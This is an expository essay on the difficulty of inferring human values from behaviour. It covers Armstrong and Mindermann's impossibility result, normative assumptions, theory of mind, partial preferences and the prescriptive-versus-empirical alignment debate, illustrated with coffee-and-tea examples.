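Armstrong's other example is the word game Codenames. Bob says "aquatic", and Alice has to guess which of four words he means. He means "dolphin", but her map of how Bob associates words puts "New York" closest to "aquatic", and each correction makes the map worse. She might be trying to win with a terrible map, or losing on purpose. Armstrong thinks we could call it an honest failure if the map were part of a larger model of Bob that Alice used whenever she saw him or thought about him. He argues that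 when a program is rich enough and well enough connected to the world, only a few interpretations of its symbols make sense. For people, brain scans might provide some of these connections, because they can show to some extent how the brain handles particular concepts.

The three-button agent at the start of *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* keeps track of which button to press, but it doesn't estimate anything, compare outcomes or learn. Even though we know its whole program, we can still read the outsider's press as coercion, liberation or a change of taste.

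In the comments on *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong defines a *proto-preference* as a partial model of a real or imagined situation, together with labels that mark some of its outcomes as better or worse. People often form proto-preferences, but the agent with the buttons has none. By this definition, the agent, unlike Alice, has no preferences at all, as one early reader of the example had said. The definition also allows two programs with the same policy to have different preferences, so Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result, which concerns only policies, doesn't apply to it.

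### How people agree about one another

People constantly judge what others want and when they are making a mistake. They usually agree that somebody is angry, or that drink makes people less rational. The impossibility result applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity and were not learned from watching behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*. One example is that people are making a mistake, rather than expressing an unusual taste, when an irrelevant number changes how much they will pay for chocolate.

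Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and errors to others a *theory of mind*. Armstrong told Kokotajlo that splitting behaviour into preferences and rationality is simple with a human theory of mind but complicated without one. People can't switch off their theory of mind, so the split always feels simple to them. Armstrong's *Ultra-simplified research agenda* applies *Moravec's paradox*, the observation that skills people use without effort are often the hardest to program. He infers that developers will have to build a theory of mind into an AI system deliberately.

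A commenter replied that the same argument would apply to recognising pictures of cats. People do this instinctively and can't explain how, but general learning methods do it better than programs designed specifically for the task. Armstrong granted that such methods might learn a theory of mind if trained on the right data. The commenter seems right about the engineering, but a program that recognises cats typically learns from pictures people have labelled. A program that learned to recognise mistakes from people's labels would get its normative assumptions from those people.

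Another reader suggested that people probably understand others by simulating them with their own brains. If so, the assumption they share is little more than "other people work like me". That would explain why people agree without having studied the question, but it offers little help to a machine that doesn't work like a person.

### Using human judgement as an assumption

Armstrong describes the problem as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", because researchers can extract the assumptions that people already use. Once a machine has these assumptions, it can infer anyone's values, whereas learning one person's values directly does not help it infer the next person's.

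*Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* describes the relevant judgements as fragments of people's internal models. They are passing thoughts such as "he's being silly" or "I'm irrational around them". Armstrong lists three ways to get at them:

- **Direct access.** A researcher examines the model inside the person's head.
- **Regret and surprise.** These reactions show that events did not match what the person's model predicted.
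- **Trusted statements.** The researcher assumes that people describe their models more or less truthfully in certain circumstances.

Regret and statements are forms of behaviour, so the impossibility result applies to them too unless the observer adds assumptions. Suppose the person in the drinks example later says, "I should have had tea." This remark is part of the person's policy, so the indifferent planner reproduces it as easily as it reproduces the choice of coffee. The remark is evidence of a wish for tea only if the observer assumes that people are usually sincere when they say such things. Armstrong expects researchers to judge sincerity using their own understanding of people. For example, they would trust a sober, relaxed person confiding in an impersonal computer more than an employee with an insecure job speaking in front of the whole office.

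In 2019 Armstrong developed the idea into a research agenda. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), the agenda leaves most of the inference to the AI system, while people supply the assumptions, the definitions and the method. It starts from *partial preferences*, which compare two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich and being poor. Researchers would mostly find these by asking short hypothetical questions that are unlikely to change the person's mind. Each partial preference has a weight, and the method combines the preferences in a weighted sum. People also have preferences about their preferences, such as wanting to be more generous, and these adjust the weights.

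Suppose the person's preference for the taste of coffee in the evening has a weight of 4, and their preference for the better sleep that follows tea has a weight of 3. Coffee then ranks higher, by 4 to 3. If the person also wishes they cared less about taste, and this halves the first weight, tea ranks higher, by 3 to 2. The method would return a zero reward only if the weights cancelled exactly for every choice. It avoids the empty answer because Armstrong chose to define these comparisons as preferences, and he acknowledges that nothing in the world required him to.

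The most persistent objection came from a commenter on *Figuring out what Alice wants*, who argued that the assumptions people use to infer values are just as impossible to identify from behaviour as the values themselves. Armstrong agreed that extracting the assumptions was no easier than extracting proto-preferences, but thought both were possible because researchers could look for them in the brain.

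The commenter had further doubts about that. If Alice imagines what Bob is thinking, her brain contains a small model of Bob with its own labels for better and worse, so a machine reading her brain would need a rule for telling Bob's wishes from hers. Someone would also have to decide whether reflexes count as values. Armstrong would exclude reflexes but include people's attitudes towards them. The commenter predicted that most neuroscientists would not expect to be able to read such models within ten years, but still considered this approach the most promising way to learn values. Armstrong admitted that his mentions of neuroscience had been a bit glib.

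### Whose judgement to use

People's judgements of rationality vary with culture and with the framing of the question, and Armstrong and Mindermann also use this variation to support Conjecture 9. Anyone who wants to use these judgements as assumptions has to decide whose to use, and when. The person's own opinion is an unreliable choice, because people are not fully aware of their own biases and, Armstrong and Mindermann add, their opinion of their own rationality is just as changeable.

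This is a smaller problem for excluding the zero reward than for finding the intended one. Observers from different cultures might disagree about whether evening coffee is a mistake, a comfort or a courtesy to a host, but hardly any would say that the person has no preferences about anything. A commenter on the *Ultra-simplified research agenda* proposed using such agreement by inferring a person's preferences under several theories of mind and keeping those that stay the same. In the drinks example, this might establish that the person wants coffee in the morning and tea at noon, but not what they want in the evening.

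### Whether there is a fact to find

Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to Hume's gap between what is and what ought to be, with the person's reward function as the "ought". One could object that what somebody wants is also a fact, like their blood pressure. Inferring a reward would then mean inferring one fact from another, and Hume's gap would appear only when somebody decided that a machine ought to serve that reward.

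Armstrong doesn't think values are facts of this kind. He told the commenter that human values don't exist in the world for a machine to learn, although people's models of one another's values do. The three-button agent gives his view some support, since we know everything about it and still can't say what it wants, but it may be too simple to want anything.

The gap is harder to avoid when a person's inner workings conflict. If a scan of the coffee drinker found both a strong pull towards coffee and a judgement that tea would be better, both findings would be facts, but somebody would still have to decide that the judgement was the value and the pull was the mistake. A machine built by someone who decided the opposite would bring coffee.

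The philosopher Daniel Dennett describes an *intentional stance*, in which we treat a thing as having beliefs and desires because this makes its actions easier to predict. Armstrong told Kokotajlo that describing someone as a planner and a reward is basically this stance, but that he uses it to learn people's preferences so that a machine can satisfy them. Kokotajlo answered that people normally take the stance when they have seen only some of a person's behaviour and want to predict the rest.

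The indifferent planner is useless for predicting what someone will do, because nobody can write it down without already knowing the person's policy. By contrast, someone who thinks a friend likes coffee at breakfast can guess what the friend will order in a hotel. Ordinary observers therefore have a reason to attribute desires to people, since doing so helps them predict behaviour. An observer who already knows the whole policy doesn't have this reason, and predictive success doesn't show that the desires that predict best are the ones a machine should satisfy.

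One reader of the 2019 agenda went further and argued that people are clusters of atoms that have preferences only within some model of them, so there are no "actual preferences" against which a machine could check its answer. Armstrong replied that this was one reason he wrote of synthesising a person's preferences rather than learning them.

If the reader is right, the reason to reject the zero reward is that people would not accept it as an account of themselves, not that it is false. But people's present opinions may be a poor standard too. The commenter on *Figuring out what Alice wants* rejected any machine that would act on values just because people currently attribute them to someone, since those people might be misinformed or philosophically confused. The commenter preferred to ask what people would conclude after reflecting for a long time. Armstrong shares the worry about blocking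 moral improvement, and wants his method to respect people's wishes about how their values should change. He is also very reluctant to discard any proto-preference completely, and would keep even an unwelcome one at a very low weight.

### Fixing the axioms before seeing the data

Another way to add assumptions is to state the rules of rational preference first, then use them to interpret people's choices. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) recommend this approach, which they call *prescriptive* alignment, in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*. In *empirical* alignment, developers fit an AI system to observed human behaviour. Rodemann and colleagues argue that people are reasonably good at stating rational principles but rather bad at following them, so a system fitted to their behaviour will copy their lapses.

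Rodemann and colleagues use *transitivity* as their main example. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice should also prefer tea to juice. If they preferred juice to tea instead, they could lose money indefinitely by paying a little for each swap from juice to coffee, coffee to tea, and tea back to juice. Many studies have found that people make circular choices like these even when they fully agree with the principle. Rodemann and colleagues attribute this to limited understanding, especially when there are many options.

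They describe a way of asking questions that prevents such circles. After each answer, the program adds every preference that follows by transitivity and never asks about those pairs. If the person says they prefer tea to coffee and coffee to juice, the program records a preference for tea over juice without asking.

This guarantees a consistent ranking, but the order of the questions can determine which one. Suppose the person would have chosen juice over tea:

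| First two questions | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| Tea or coffee, coffee or juice | tea, coffee, juice |
| Coffee or juice, juice or tea | coffee, juice, tea |
| Juice or tea, tea or coffee | juice, tea, coffee |

If the person's tastes have not changed, the axiom implies that at least one of the three answers is a mistake, but it doesn't determine which one. The program discards whichever answer it would have asked for last.

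Transitivity also doesn't rule out the zero reward, because someone who is indifferent between all drinks has consistent preferences. It can't rule out any reward function, since ranking options by number always gives a consistent order, even when that order is reversed. To rule out indifference, researchers need a more substantive axiom, such as the economists' assumption that shoppers always prefer some nearby basket to the one they have.

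Rodemann and colleagues expect broad agreement on axioms of rationality. Such agreement is plausible for transitivity but less so for the independence axiom, which is at issue in the Allais paradox. An observer who assumed independence in advance would be taking one side of an unresolved disagreement.

Their evidence from language models is also indirect. They compared two methods of choosing each next word when GPT-2 XL, a language model, generates text. In all three data sets, one method scored higher on similarity to human writing, which they class as an empirical measure, and the other scored higher on coherence and variety, which they class as a prescriptive measure. Human judges also preferred the second method in all three, with between 57 and 73 per cent choosing its text for coherence and about 61 per cent for fluency. The experiment suggests that imitating human writing is a poor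 way to please readers. But the prescriptive measure was judged better because it agreed with people's observed preferences, so the experiment gives no reason to trust axioms over those preferences when the two conflict.

Rodemann and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view that fitting a system to human behaviour may be better when the goal is good performance on a specific task. They ask for a middle ground and allow observations to inform axioms.

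A broader criticism applies to axioms of rational choice in general. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, annotated 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most relied heavily on preferences without defining values. They object that AI researchers have long used idealised rational agents in place of a deep understanding of what people value. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes that even methods that learn from human feedback assume that a reward or utility function represents people's preferences well. If some values can't be compared on a single scale, a person may have no ranking between two options without being confused or indifferent. Under an axiom that requires a complete ranking, the person would have to choose anyway, and the machine would record the choice as something they wanted.
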